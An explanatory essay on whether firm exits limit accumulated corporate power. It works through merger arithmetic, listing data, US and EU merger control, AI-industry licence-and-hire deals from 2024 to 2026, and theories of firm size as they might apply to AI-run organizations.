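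Even when a takeover removes bad managers, their authority passes intact to the acquirer's managers, who now run a larger company and, if Singh was right about size, are harder to remove.

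## Does firm death limit accumulated power if most deaths are acquisitions?

People sometimes answer worries about powerful companies by pointing out that companies do not last. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Large firms die.
2. When a firm dies, the assets, people and influence it had gathered disperse.
3. So no firm's power lasts.

The exit records clearly support the claim that large firms die, but the claim that their deaths disperse what they accumulated is much weaker. It holds for liquidations, but most large firms exit through acquisitions, which add their assets to the buyer's. Accumulated power, meaning the lasting command over assets, people and rules that an organization has built up, can therefore outlive the organization.

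### Reading the Fortune 500

The economist Mark Perry argues in FEE's *Only 53 US Companies Have Been on the Fortune 500 since 1955* (2018) that the "constant turnover in the Fortune 500 is a positive sign" because it reflects creative destruction, the process by which new firms with better products displace old ones. Perry compares a company's sales to votes that consumers cast with their dollars. On this view, companies fell off the list because consumers chose to buy from others.

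Perry's article is about economic dynamism, and the argument about power goes further. But both depend on what happened to the companies that left the list, and Perry's figure of 89% combines companies that went bankrupt, merged or merely shrank. Quaker Oats, for example, left because PepsiCo bought it. People still buy the cereal, and their "votes" now count towards PepsiCo's total.

Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk dispute Perry's reading in their Mind Matters article *Destructing the Creative Destruction Myth*, concluding that "nimble startups replacing ossified relics is a myth". The average age of the 100 largest American companies rose from 63 years in 1955 to 100 in 2020. The number of food companies among them fell from 20 to 4, which Smith and Funk attribute to mergers, and the number of chemical companies fell from 8 to 1. Only the growth in information and communication companies, from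 6 to 17, looks to them like creative destruction.

Smith and Funk's comparison exaggerates the change, because the banks and retailers that Fortune added to its list in 1995 would have pushed some food companies out of the top 100 even without any mergers. The additions also exaggerate the rise in average age, since many of the banks and insurers were founded in the nineteenth century. But Ma and colleagues compared only industrial companies and also found that the leading group had grown much older. Smith and Funk are probably right that start-ups explain little of the turnover, even if their table overstates how much of it came from mergers.

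### Sixteen firms

A small example separates the death of firms from the dispersal of what they hold. Suppose sixteen firms each have a sixteenth of a market. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares:

16 × (1/16)² = 0.0625.

A market with a single firm would score 1.

Suppose a market has sixteen equal firms and half of the names disappear every decade. If an entrant of the same size replaces each one, the concentration index stays at 0.0625. If the firms instead merge in pairs and nobody enters, eight firms remain after ten years, four after twenty and two after thirty, and the index rises to 0.125, then 0.25, then 0.5. In both cases about fourteen of the original sixteen names are gone after thirty years, so the survival rate of names doesn't show whether the market has sixteen equal competitors or two.

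This comparison changes both how firms die and whether anyone replaces them. Suppose instead that eight firms close, their customers spread evenly over the other eight, and nobody enters. The index rises to 0.125, as it did with mergers. Liquidation disperses a firm's assets, but its customers may move to the firms that remain, so keeping the index low depends on new firms entering.

How a firm dies still matters because it affects how easily newcomers can enter. A liquidation puts plants, equipment and experienced staff on the market, where a newcomer can buy or hire them. A merger leaves them with a firm that already competes in the same industry. The merged firm also gets the combined market share at once, whereas a closed firm's rivals have to win its customers.

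| What happens each decade | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms die; equal entrants replace them | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Firms merge in pairs; nobody enters | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half the firms close; survivors share their customers | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Firms merge in pairs; many tiny entrants take a fifth of the market | 0.0625 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

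In the last row, the entrants are too small to add noticeably to the index. They take a fifth of the established firms' sales, which multiplies those firms' part of the index by 0.8², or 0.64. Mergers double it, so the index grows by 28% a decade (2 × 0.64 = 1.28). To hold the index steady, tiny entrants would have to take about 29% of the market every decade, which is the share *e* that solves (1 − *e*)² = 0.5.

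### Counting the firms inside their buyers

Eckbo and Lithell (2023), in *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics*, built a count of American listed companies that treats an acquired firm as still present inside its buyer. They wanted to explain why the number of listings halved after 1996. The ordinary count rises when a company lists and falls when one leaves the exchange for any reason. Their adjusted count changes each year by

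The net flow of businesses into stock market ownership is the total entering minus the total leaving. Businesses enter through stock market debuts, purchases of private firms by listed companies, and other new listings. They leave when private buyers acquire listed firms or subsidiaries, and through other delistings.

When one listed company buys another, the adjusted count does not move. To keep the sums consistent, Eckbo and Lithell also give each listed company an index *N* of the firms it has absorbed since 1980. After a purchase,

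new *N* = old *N* + 1 + the target's own *N*.

If a company that has absorbed two firms buys a listed company that has absorbed three, its *N* rises to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. If a private buyer later takes the combined company off the exchange, the ordinary count falls by one and the adjusted count by seven. Acquired private firms count only if they were large enough to have listed, which Eckbo and Lithell define as larger than the smallest 1% of listed companies in the same industry. The private targets were about as large as the median listed company.

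Between 1980 and 2020 the ordinary count averaged 5,108 companies and the adjusted count 10,907, so the average listed company contained roughly one other. From 1996 to 2020 the ordinary count fell by 3,692, or about half, while the adjusted count fell by 84, or less than 1%. Mergers between two listed companies account for about two-thirds of the difference, and purchases of private firms for the rest.

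Eckbo and Lithell regard this as good news for the stock market, since acquired firms have stayed under public ownership after losing their own listings. But the same figures weaken the argument that firm death limits accumulated power. In 2020, 3,633 listed companies contained 12,195 formerly separate firms, an average of 3.4 each. Their figures imply a ratio of about 1.7 in 1996. The number of firms, including those acquired, barely changed over that period, while the number of boards controlling them fell by half.

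Part of that rise comes from the method. The count treats every listed company in 1980 as a single firm, whatever it had bought earlier, so the ratio was almost certain to grow. The count also subtracts subsidiaries that are sold to private buyers but not those that are closed, and acquirers close many of the sites they buy within three years. The 12,195 is better read as the number of firms that the listed companies own, including those that have closed.

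### The disagreement over missing companies

Doidge and colleagues estimate that the United States has far fewer listed companies than it should, given its wealth and its legal protection of investors. They call this shortfall the listing gap. In 2023 the gap was 7,162 companies, compared with 4,315 that were listed. Other developed countries had 24.5 listed companies per million people, almost twice the American figure of 12.9.

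Eckbo and Lithell subtracted changes that affected every country and estimated that 3,538 American companies were missing in 2020. When they added acquired firms back to their buyers in all 74 countries, the gap became a surplus of 38, too small to distinguish from zero. Mergers are therefore enough, at least statistically, to account for the missing companies.

Doidge and colleagues accept that a firm's assets do not disappear when someone buys it, but they doubt that this settles whether the country is better off. If listed firms merge to gain market power, the number of listings falls and concentration rises, and they think it "likely no accident" that the listing gap grew while American merger enforcement was weak. They also point out that concentration can rise without mergers, because some firms innovate better or because new technology favours large ones. In such cases, keeping firms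 small could make production less efficient.

Share prices cannot show whether mergers increase firms' power. Eckbo and Lithell show that the mergers behind the decline in the number of listed companies mostly raised the combined value of buyer and target, and the total value of listed companies nearly tripled between 1996 and 2023 after inflation. But shareholders gain both when a merger lowers costs and when it lets the firm raise prices or hold down wages. Doidge and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% of the return on American shares from 1989 to 2017 came from a shift of rewards towards shareholders, compared with 25% from economic growth.

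In 2022, only 4,099 of the 632,513 US firms with at least 20 employees were listed. A fall in the number of listed companies therefore shows that control of the largest businesses has become more concentrated, but it is weak evidence of how many competitors a customer can choose from in any one market.

### How much concentration comes from mergers

When firms with market shares *a* and *b* merge, the Herfindahl index immediately rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. The later effect is harder to measure because the merged firm may gain or lose customers, its rivals may respond, and some targets would have shrunk anyway.

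The clearest historical case is the wave of mergers in American manufacturing between 1895 and 1904. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), the historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into consolidations. Of the 93 consolidations whose market shares she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40% of their industry when they formed, and 42 controlled at least 70%. Many of these industries had high fixed costs and had just been through price wars in the depression of the 1890s. The law also encouraged mergers, because courts struck down price-fixing agreements between rivals but were slow to object when the same rivals became one company.

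Nearly all of those 1,800 firms died in the sense that they lost their independence, and for a time their deaths produced some of the most concentrated industries in American history. Many of the new companies then lost market share. U.S. Steel, which combined several of the largest steelmakers in 1901, made about two-thirds of the country's steel in its first full year. Its high prices let competitors expand, and by 1911 its share had fallen to about half. A century after its founding, its share was about 8%. The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in 2025.

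This erosion is the best historical support for the view that power acquired by merger does not last, but it was slow. U.S. Steel still made half of the country's steel ten years after its creation, and its decline by 2001 did little for the people who worked for it or bought from it in 1911. The courts, as well as entrants, reduced the power of the period's giants. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil and American Tobacco in 1911, though some of the pieces of Standard Oil later recombined, most famously when Exxon bought Mobil in 1999.

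For later periods, estimates of how much mergers contributed to concentration vary with the method. Leslie Hannah and John Kay attributed almost all of the rise in British industrial concentration between 1957 and 1969 to mergers. Peter Hart and Roger Clarke, using different data, attributed closer to half. By either estimate, mergers were a major cause of the rise in Britain in those years, but neither estimate can easily be applied to other countries or decades.

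The longer American record suggests that other causes of concentration can be just as strong. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, which points to economies of scale. Whatever the cause, the findings count against the argument that firm death limits accumulated power, because the largest companies' share of assets rose over roughly the same period in which most of the leading companies ceased to exist as independent firms.

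### Who may buy in the United States

Merger control laws let an authority block an acquisition or attach conditions to it. They can influence who takes over a dying firm's business, but they cannot stop the firm from dying. If a small competitor or a newcomer buys the firm, the market may stay about as concentrated as before.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it, and since 1976 companies have had to notify both agencies before completing a large deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that the companies must usually wait 30 days, or longer if either agency asks for more information. Congress required advance notice because officials had found it very hard to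 separate companies after they merged.

Most deals go through without investigation. Only about 15–20% of American deals are large enough to require notice to the antitrust agencies, and 92% of those prompt no further questions. The agencies look closely at 1–2% of all deals before they close. That figure understates the law's influence, because lawyers talk companies out of some mergers that would plainly fail review, and nearly all of the largest deals require notice.

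The agencies' main test for mergers between competitors uses the Herfindahl index, with market shares written as percentages, so the maximum is 10,000 instead of 1. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

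The test permits every merger among the sixteen firms in the first decade. Each firm has 6.25% of the market, so a merger adds 2 × 6.25 × 6.25, or 78 points, and all eight mergers together bring the index to 1,250. In the second decade each merger adds 312.5 points. The first takes the index to 1,562.5, which is still acceptable, but the second would take it to 1,875, above the limit. If the agencies won every case, seven firms would remain instead of two. Under the looser limits of 2,500 and 200 points that the agencies used from 2010 to 2023, the firms could have kept merging until four remained.

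The limits therefore slow the process and stop it well short of a monopoly, but they allow a good deal of concentration first. The agencies can also challenge a merger below these limits, for instance if it is part of a trend of consolidation or a series of purchases by the same buyer. The guidelines reflect only the agencies' own policy, and they do not bind the courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

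The Biden administration issued the guidelines in 2023, and the law firm Vedder reports that both agencies decided to keep them after the change of government. But in February 2026 a federal court struck down an expanded notification form that asked companies about, among other things, their acquisitions over the previous five years. The court found that the FTC had not named any illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The FTC has appealed.

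Politics also now has more influence on which deals regulators fight. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Department of Justice is. The FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Some state attorneys general have begun acting alone. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that while federal officials settled several cases in that period, states took on Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, a rival broadcaster.

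Merger control has never been a general limit on the size of organizations, and a test based on market shares misses some kinds of power entirely. If a steelmaker buys an insurer, the concentration index does not change in either market, but one board now controls the assets and staff of both firms. The buyer's wealth and influence over lawmakers may also grow.

### New rules in the European Union

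The European Commission reviews mergers large enough to affect the EU as a whole to decide whether they would significantly impede effective competition. On 7 December 2026 it adopted new guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from January 2027. The legal test stays the same, as *Antitrust* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers blog, noted of the draft.

*EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists the main changes. The guidelines explain when a merger that increases a company's scale may help competition, and give more detail on how the Commission will weigh benefits that take years to appear. They cover killer acquisitions for the first time, and include an "innovation shield" to reassure start-ups and their investors that the Commission will not object to unproblematic deals. Commission President Ursula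 von der Leyen wants European companies to reach the size they need to become "global champions".

Under the old rules, the European Commission approved more than 99% of mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). Writing for the consumer organization BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the margin between prices and costs. In *Merger Control Meets Industrial Policy With the New EU Merger Guidelines*, Stöhr and Budzinski warned that the draft guidelines risked entrenching established companies by mixing competition and industrial policy.

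Industry pressed in the opposite direction. ERT, which represents the leaders of large European industrial companies, asked the Commission to put less emphasis on preventing mergers and more on what good mergers contribute (ERT, 2026). ERT's marked-up copy of the draft also connects merger control with the balance of power in a democracy. That connection is much closer to the worry about accumulated power than the legal test, which concerns only competition.

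### The failing-firm defence

Merger control has an exception for dying firms. If a firm is about to leave the market anyway, a rival that buys it may not reduce competition at all. Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* sets out three requirements, which come from the Supreme Court:

- the firm probably faces failure, which means more than falling sales or a few years of losses;
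- it has little or no prospect of reorganizing successfully in bankruptcy;
- the proposed buyer is the only one available.

The last requirement is that the firm made a genuine effort to find a buyer who would do less harm to competition. Any offer above liquidation value, meaning the most the assets could fetch outside the market, counts as a reasonable alternative.

This can prevent a troubled firm's assets from going to the most powerful buyer, at the expense of the firm's creditors. The firm in the earlier example would fetch $40 million in liquidation, and is worth $55 million to its best buyer and $50 million to a second bidder. If the best buyer is the market leader and the second bidder is a small competitor, the leader cannot use the defence, because an offer of $41 million from the small competitor would defeat it. The creditors would have received at least about $50 million in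 an open auction, but with the leader excluded, they may have to accept anything above $40 million.

Where the failing-firm defence succeeds, blocking the purchase might not have dispersed much power. Suppose the leader has 40% of a market and the failing firm has 10%. A purchase gives the leader 50%. If the failing firm closes instead and its customers spread over the remaining firms in proportion to their size, the leader ends up with 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%. The purchase does add to the leader's power, but it leaves the leader's share only about six percentage points higher than closure would.

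The EU has a similar defence, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz observed that the April 2026 draft kept strict conditions for it. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, a critique of the draft, calls mergers "exit mechanisms" that move people and capital to more productive firms. It argues for a wider exception that would cover "zombie" firms, which are not legally bankrupt but survive only because lenders keep extending their loans or governments support them. Such firms tie up capital and discourage better competitors from entering.

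The proposed test is whether another buyer exists who would preserve competition, and whether selling the assets separately would recreate a comparable competitor in time. Separate sales often wouldn't, since a liquidation usually scatters the firm's teams. But a wider exception would also allow strong companies to absorb weak rivals that were still keeping prices down. The critique concedes this, and accepts that its reforms would let some harmful mergers through. The risk is greater still for anyone concerned about accumulated power, because the company best placed to rescue a struggling rival is often the largest in the industry.

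### Do acquirers keep the power they buy?

Acquirers often pay too much, which makes their shareholders poorer but does not usually reduce what their managers control. Overpayment therefore gives limited support to defenders of the argument from firm death who accept that acquisitions transfer power but deny that it builds up. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz found that shareholders of American acquirers lost $240 billion around the announcements of deals made from 1998 to 2001. But if a company pays $15 billion for a business worth $10 billion, its shareholders lose $5 billion while its managers gain $10 billion of assets to run. The loss limits the managers' power only if it leads to debts the company cannot carry or makes investors unwilling to finance the next purchase.

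Acquirers also tend to lose some of the market share they bought. The economist Dennis Mueller compared the market shares of American manufacturers in 1950 and 1972 and found that acquired businesses had lost considerably more share than similar ones that stayed independent. Acquirers also later sell many businesses, usually to another company. The losses of market share limit accumulated power and explain why a century of mergers has not left every industry with a single owner. But acquirers lose share to competitors, so this limit is weakest where a merger has removed the competitors most able to take it.

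New firms are therefore the most important part of the reply. Department of Justice officials accept possible entry as an answer to a merger challenge only if it would be timely, likely and large enough to replace the lost competition, and they observe that entry takes a long time in most industries. Amazon and Google show that newcomers can still reach the very top, but most promising private firms are more likely to be sold. Eckbo and Lithell count 10,567 companies that first listed on American exchanges between 1980 and 2020, and 9,481 private firms that were large enough to list but were bought by listed companies. Each purchase may have rewarded a founder and encouraged others to start companies, as *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* argues, but it also made a possible rival part of an established firm.

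The people who ran an acquired firm usually lose control of it. For anyone who mainly fears a particular person or family holding power for life, an acquisition can end that power over the firm as completely as a liquidation would. The change matters less to people who deal with the business from outside. After PepsiCo acquired Quaker in 2001, a farmer who sold oats to Quaker was negotiating with a company backed by PepsiCo's money and other brands, and the departure of Quaker's old directors did not improve the farmer's position.

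## How have AI companies been leaving the market since 2024?

People run today's AI companies, so the exits of these companies are only indirect evidence about AI-run organizations. Some founders sell because they want the money or would rather do research than look for investors, and AI systems might have neither motive. Still, the value of an AI company lies mostly in software, computing power and a few specialists, so its exit shows what buyers do when there are no factories to take over. The value of an AI-run organization would probably lie in the same things.

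Many of these companies have made licence-and-hire deals, in which a larger company licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The table treats these deals as partial exits because the developer stays legally independent. It also includes companies that failed.

| Date | Company | Route | Price | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Inflection (chatbots) | Licence and hire, Microsoft | $650m | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most staff |
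| Apr 2024 | Ghost Autonomy (self-driving software) | Closure | None | Operations ended |
| Jun 2024 | Adept (AI agents) | Licence and hire, Amazon | Undisclosed | Chief executive and part of the team |
| Aug 2024 | Character.AI (chatbots) | Licence and hire, Google | $2.5bn | Founders and some researchers; the chatbot service stayed |
| Aug 2024 | Covariant (robotics) | Licence and hire, Amazon | Undisclosed | Founders and about a quarter of staff |
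| Feb 2025 | Humane (wearable AI device) | Asset sale, HP | $116m | Most staff, software and patents; the device was discontinued |
| May 2025 | Builder.ai (app building) | Insolvency | None | Most staff lost their jobs |
| Jun 2025 | Scale AI (training data) | Sale of a 49% stake, Meta | $14.8bn | Chief executive; some large customers left |
| Jul 2025 | Windsurf (coding tools) | Licence and hire, Google; Cognition bought the rest | $2.4bn from Google | Chief executive and about 40 staff to Google; product and customers to Cognition |
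| Sep 2025 | Enfabrica (chips) | Licence and hire, Nvidia | $900m | Chief executive and other staff |
| Dec 2025 | Groq (chips) | Licence and hire, Nvidia | $20bn | Chief executive, president and most staff; the cloud service stayed |
| Jan 2026 | Hume AI (voice) | Licence and hire, Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Chief executive and seven engineers |
| Feb 2026 | xAI (the Grok models) | Acquisition, SpaceX | Paid in shares | The whole company, including the social network X |
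| May 2026 | Contextual AI (business AI) | Licence and hire, Google DeepMind | $80–90m | The team |
| Aug 2026 | Cursor (coding tools) | Acquisition, SpaceX | $60bn | The whole company |
| Aug 2026 | Poolside (coding models) | Licence and hire, Nvidia | $6bn, plus $1bn for a stake | Job offers to 109 staff; the founders stayed |
| Nov 2026 | Decart (AI start-up) | Asset sale, Amazon | $7.5bn | Key assets |

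Buyers rarely publish what they paid, so most of the prices come from press reports. Tunguz, an investor who writes about start-ups, gives the prices for Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI. FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* gives the price for Windsurf. The Contextual AI figure is from AESOP Academy (2026), and the Decart figure is from Deutscher's *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (2026).

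Ten of the seventeen cases are licence-and-hire deals, two are purchases of whole companies and two are outright failures. Humane could count as a third failure, since HP bought it for about half of what investors had put in, and customers' devices stopped working ten days after the announcement. These proportions don't show how common each kind of exit is, because billion-dollar deals make the news while most failed start-ups close quietly. Tunguz counts 1,271 AI acquisitions with undisclosed prices in 2025, up from 398 in 2020, but there were also many more AI companies to buy.

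In a licence-and-hire deal, the company keeps its name, board and registration but much of its team leaves, which is roughly the reverse of an ordinary acquisition. A researcher who inferred exits from a company register would therefore count Inflection as a survivor.

### Inside a licence-and-hire deal

Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside is one of the best documented. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and Poolside built models that write software, mainly for governments and defence. According to *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (Kwon, 2026), Poolside's founders told shareholders that they had needed to raise $2 billion within six weeks in late 2025 to secure a large cluster of chips. They failed to raise it in time and lost the cluster.

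The terms come from Poolside's letter to its investors, which Dina (2026) describes in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. The deal has four parts:

1. Nvidia pays Poolside $6 billion to license its "model factory", the software it used to build models. The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can go on using the software and license it to others.
2. Nvidia offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees. Kwon reports that they will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of models.
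3. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.
4. Nvidia invests $1 billion in what remains, which the two companies value at $12 billion before the investment. That gives Nvidia 1 ÷ 13, or about 7.7%.

Poolside's investors are paid much as they would be in a sale, but they also keep their shares. The company keeps its three founders, the rest of its staff, its technology and $1 billion in new money. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to obtain a team.

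The $12 billion valuation suggests that most of Poolside's value stayed with the company, but Nvidia agreed to it while negotiating a much larger payment to Poolside, so it is not the price an independent buyer would have offered. Groq is a more useful guide because more time has passed. It announced a similar deal in December 2025, which one of its investors valued at $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq*, 2025). Eight months later Groq raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion. If those figures are right, about 85% of the combined value (20 ÷ 23.5) had gone with the licence and the staff. Even this overstates the value of what was left, because the $3.5 billion partly reflects new money, some of it Nvidia's.

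The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Emerging Technology* that these deals often hollow out the company that remains. At Windsurf, the roughly 250 employees whom Google did not hire kept the product and worked under an interim chief executive, but Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the company a few days later.

Employees in licence-and-hire deals receive individual job offers. Kim found that staff in ordinary acquisitions leave quickly partly because they never chose their new employer, so people who accept these offers may stay longer. However, they may have little choice about moving if everyone they work with is leaving.

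### Why merger review may not apply

American law requires companies to notify regulators of large purchases of shares or assets, but not of hiring. A non-exclusive licence usually does not count as an asset purchase, but an exclusive one can, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. The law also exempts stakes of up to 10% if the buyer is a passive investor. Nvidia's 7.7% stake in Poolside is below that limit, but Nvidia does not seem very passive, since it has just hired 109 of Poolside's staff.

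Avoiding notification does not make a deal legal. The Clayton Act's ban on harmful acquisitions applies whether or not the companies have to report them, and the authorities can argue that a licence and a team together amount to a business. They have looked at several of these deals on that basis:

- **United States.** The FTC began examining Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept in 2024, but has taken neither to court. In January 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, signalled that it was watching such deals more closely, as a legal note on Mondaq reports. Ferguson pointed out that technology companies had not notified some recent ones, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).
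- **United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.
- **European Union.** The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger. But the deal was too small for automatic review, and the countries that had asked the Commission to step in withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that it could not take cases from countries with no power to review them. Germany's competition authority later said that such a deal could fall under German merger law, but that Inflection had done too little business in the country.

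British and European authorities therefore hold that they can review such deals whatever their form. TensorFeed, a site that follows the AI industry, notes that neither the FTC nor the European Commission has blocked such a deal. Some American lawmakers want a tougher response and have criticized Nvidia's deals as a way around merger review, as Yang reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*.

Even full review might not have stopped many of these deals. If a company with 40% of a market bought a start-up with 0.5%, the American concentration index would rise by 2 × 40 × 0.5, or 40 points, well below the 100 at which the authorities may presume harm. They would have to show that the start-up was likely to become an important competitor, or that the deal was one of a harmful series. The second argument might apply to Nvidia. It paid $900 million in its deal with Enfabrica, described in Entrepreneur's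 *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*, and has since repeated the arrangement with Groq and Poolside.

### Do computing costs push developers to combine?

Industry executives put the cost of one gigawatt of computing power at around $50 billion, according to LexisNexis. If two developers each need a gigawatt to train their models, a merged company could train one set of models and save up to $50 billion. It would save much less on the computing used to answer customers' requests, because it would still have both sets of customers.

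An undated forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicts that mergers could leave two or three major companies within two years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The post argues that rivals can copy any developer's methods within six to twelve months, so only computing power gives a lasting advantage. It suggests that xAI could merge with Meta, or OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple.

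Judging by the dates in the replies, the post is from about 2024, and its prediction has failed. None of the suggested mergers has happened, although xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese developers still compete with one another.

The replies give several reasons why the prediction might fail. Training a model of a given quality becomes cheaper over time, so a developer content to follow the leaders can spend much less. Nvidia seemed to be limiting how many chips any one customer could buy. According to one reply, a company successful enough to justify a $200 billion training system could probably raise the money on its own, while a less successful one might simply stop expanding.

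Computing costs seem to have influenced some exits. Poolside made its deal within a year of losing its cluster. Cursor explained its sale by saying that SpaceX would give it "access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models). *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a partnership in April had already given SpaceX the right to buy Cursor, and that the two companies trained the model Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Cursor's data.

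SpaceX's purchase of xAI is weaker evidence. Elon Musk ran both companies, so the deal kept xAI under his control. The newsletter article *xAI Blasts Off* observes that the deal gave xAI's research access to more money, but Musk had other ways to finance xAI, since Tesla had just invested $2 billion in it. According to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, Musk's main argument was that data centres in space would provide cheap computing, an idea that is still largely theoretical.

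Leading developers can now raise tens of billions of dollars without being acquired. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock offering (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026, *Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO💰, Nvidia rejects Huang’s return🚪, OpenAI launches GPT-6.2🚀*), which would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts of data center capacity at $50 billion a gigawatt. But a stock offering can also lead to more acquisitions. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor days after going public.

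Few smaller developers have this option. SoftwareSeni, a software company that blogs about the industry, reports that four organizations received close to two-thirds of the $188 billion invested in AI companies in the first quarter of 2026. The remaining $63 billion or so is a lot for a start-up that makes voice software, but not for several companies that each want a gigawatt of data center capacity.

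New developers are still appearing. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first funding round. In December 2026 Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has 43 staff, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Medium-sized developers have also bought companies. Mistral bought the advertising start-up Pimento, its third purchase of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*), and Cohere bought two start-ups (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*).

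Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also lower the cost of competing. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model used about $5.6 million of computing, not counting earlier experiments, and in January 2025 it released a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one. A new company can adapt such a model instead of training its own from scratch. But free models make it harder for a small developer to charge for a similar one, so they may increase both entry and exit.

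Developers can also share costs without merging. Kwon reports that in March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to pool data, expertise and computing power for open models.

High computing costs therefore seem to push developers that cannot raise enough money towards companies that already have chips or cash. No two leading developers have merged yet, even though they would save the most by training one set of models instead of two.

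### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI committed to an unusual kind of exit in its 2018 charter, which ETO AGORA reproduces. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

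Under this commitment, OpenAI and a rival would have combined their efforts without either buying the other. OpenAI could have remained independent while giving up its main activity, and its shareholders might have received nothing. The commitment also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success, and to work out the details case by case. An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might have broken competition law, even if they had good reasons for it.

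OpenAI never invoked the clause promising to step aside, and it no longer appears to hold to it. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise. Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

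## Would cheaper coordination lead AI-run organizations to merge?

A merger can spread a large fixed cost, such as training a model, over more customers. If nothing else mattered, firms would keep merging until one owned everything. Human firms stop far short of that, mainly because large organizations are hard to run. Large organizations run by AI might be much easier to manage. But AI might also make it cheaper for separate organizations to work together under a contract, which would give them less reason to merge.

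### Why human firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need in a market. His answer was that using a market has what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and making sure the supplier keeps to them. An employer avoids many of these by telling an employee what to do, but has coordination costs instead, the costs of keeping the parts of one organization working together. Coase argued that a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it. Coordination costs rise with size, partly because managers who oversee more activities make more mistakes.

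The economist Oliver Williamson gave another reason in 1967. The head of a large firm cannot talk to every worker, so each level of management summarizes the reports going up and interprets the orders coming down, and some of the meaning is lost at every step.

Suppose each manager supervises five people, and each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended. Workers and managers are each paid 1, and a worker who followed the owner's intentions perfectly would produce 2. If the workers are four steps below the top, the firm has 625 workers and 156 managers. The workers carry out 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the owner's intentions, so the firm produces 820, pays 781 in wages and makes a profit of 39. With one level fewer, the profit is 26. With one more, the firm employs 3,906 people and loses about 215. If each level carried out 99% instead of 90%, adding a fifteenth level would still raise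 profits, though the firm would then need 30 billion workers.

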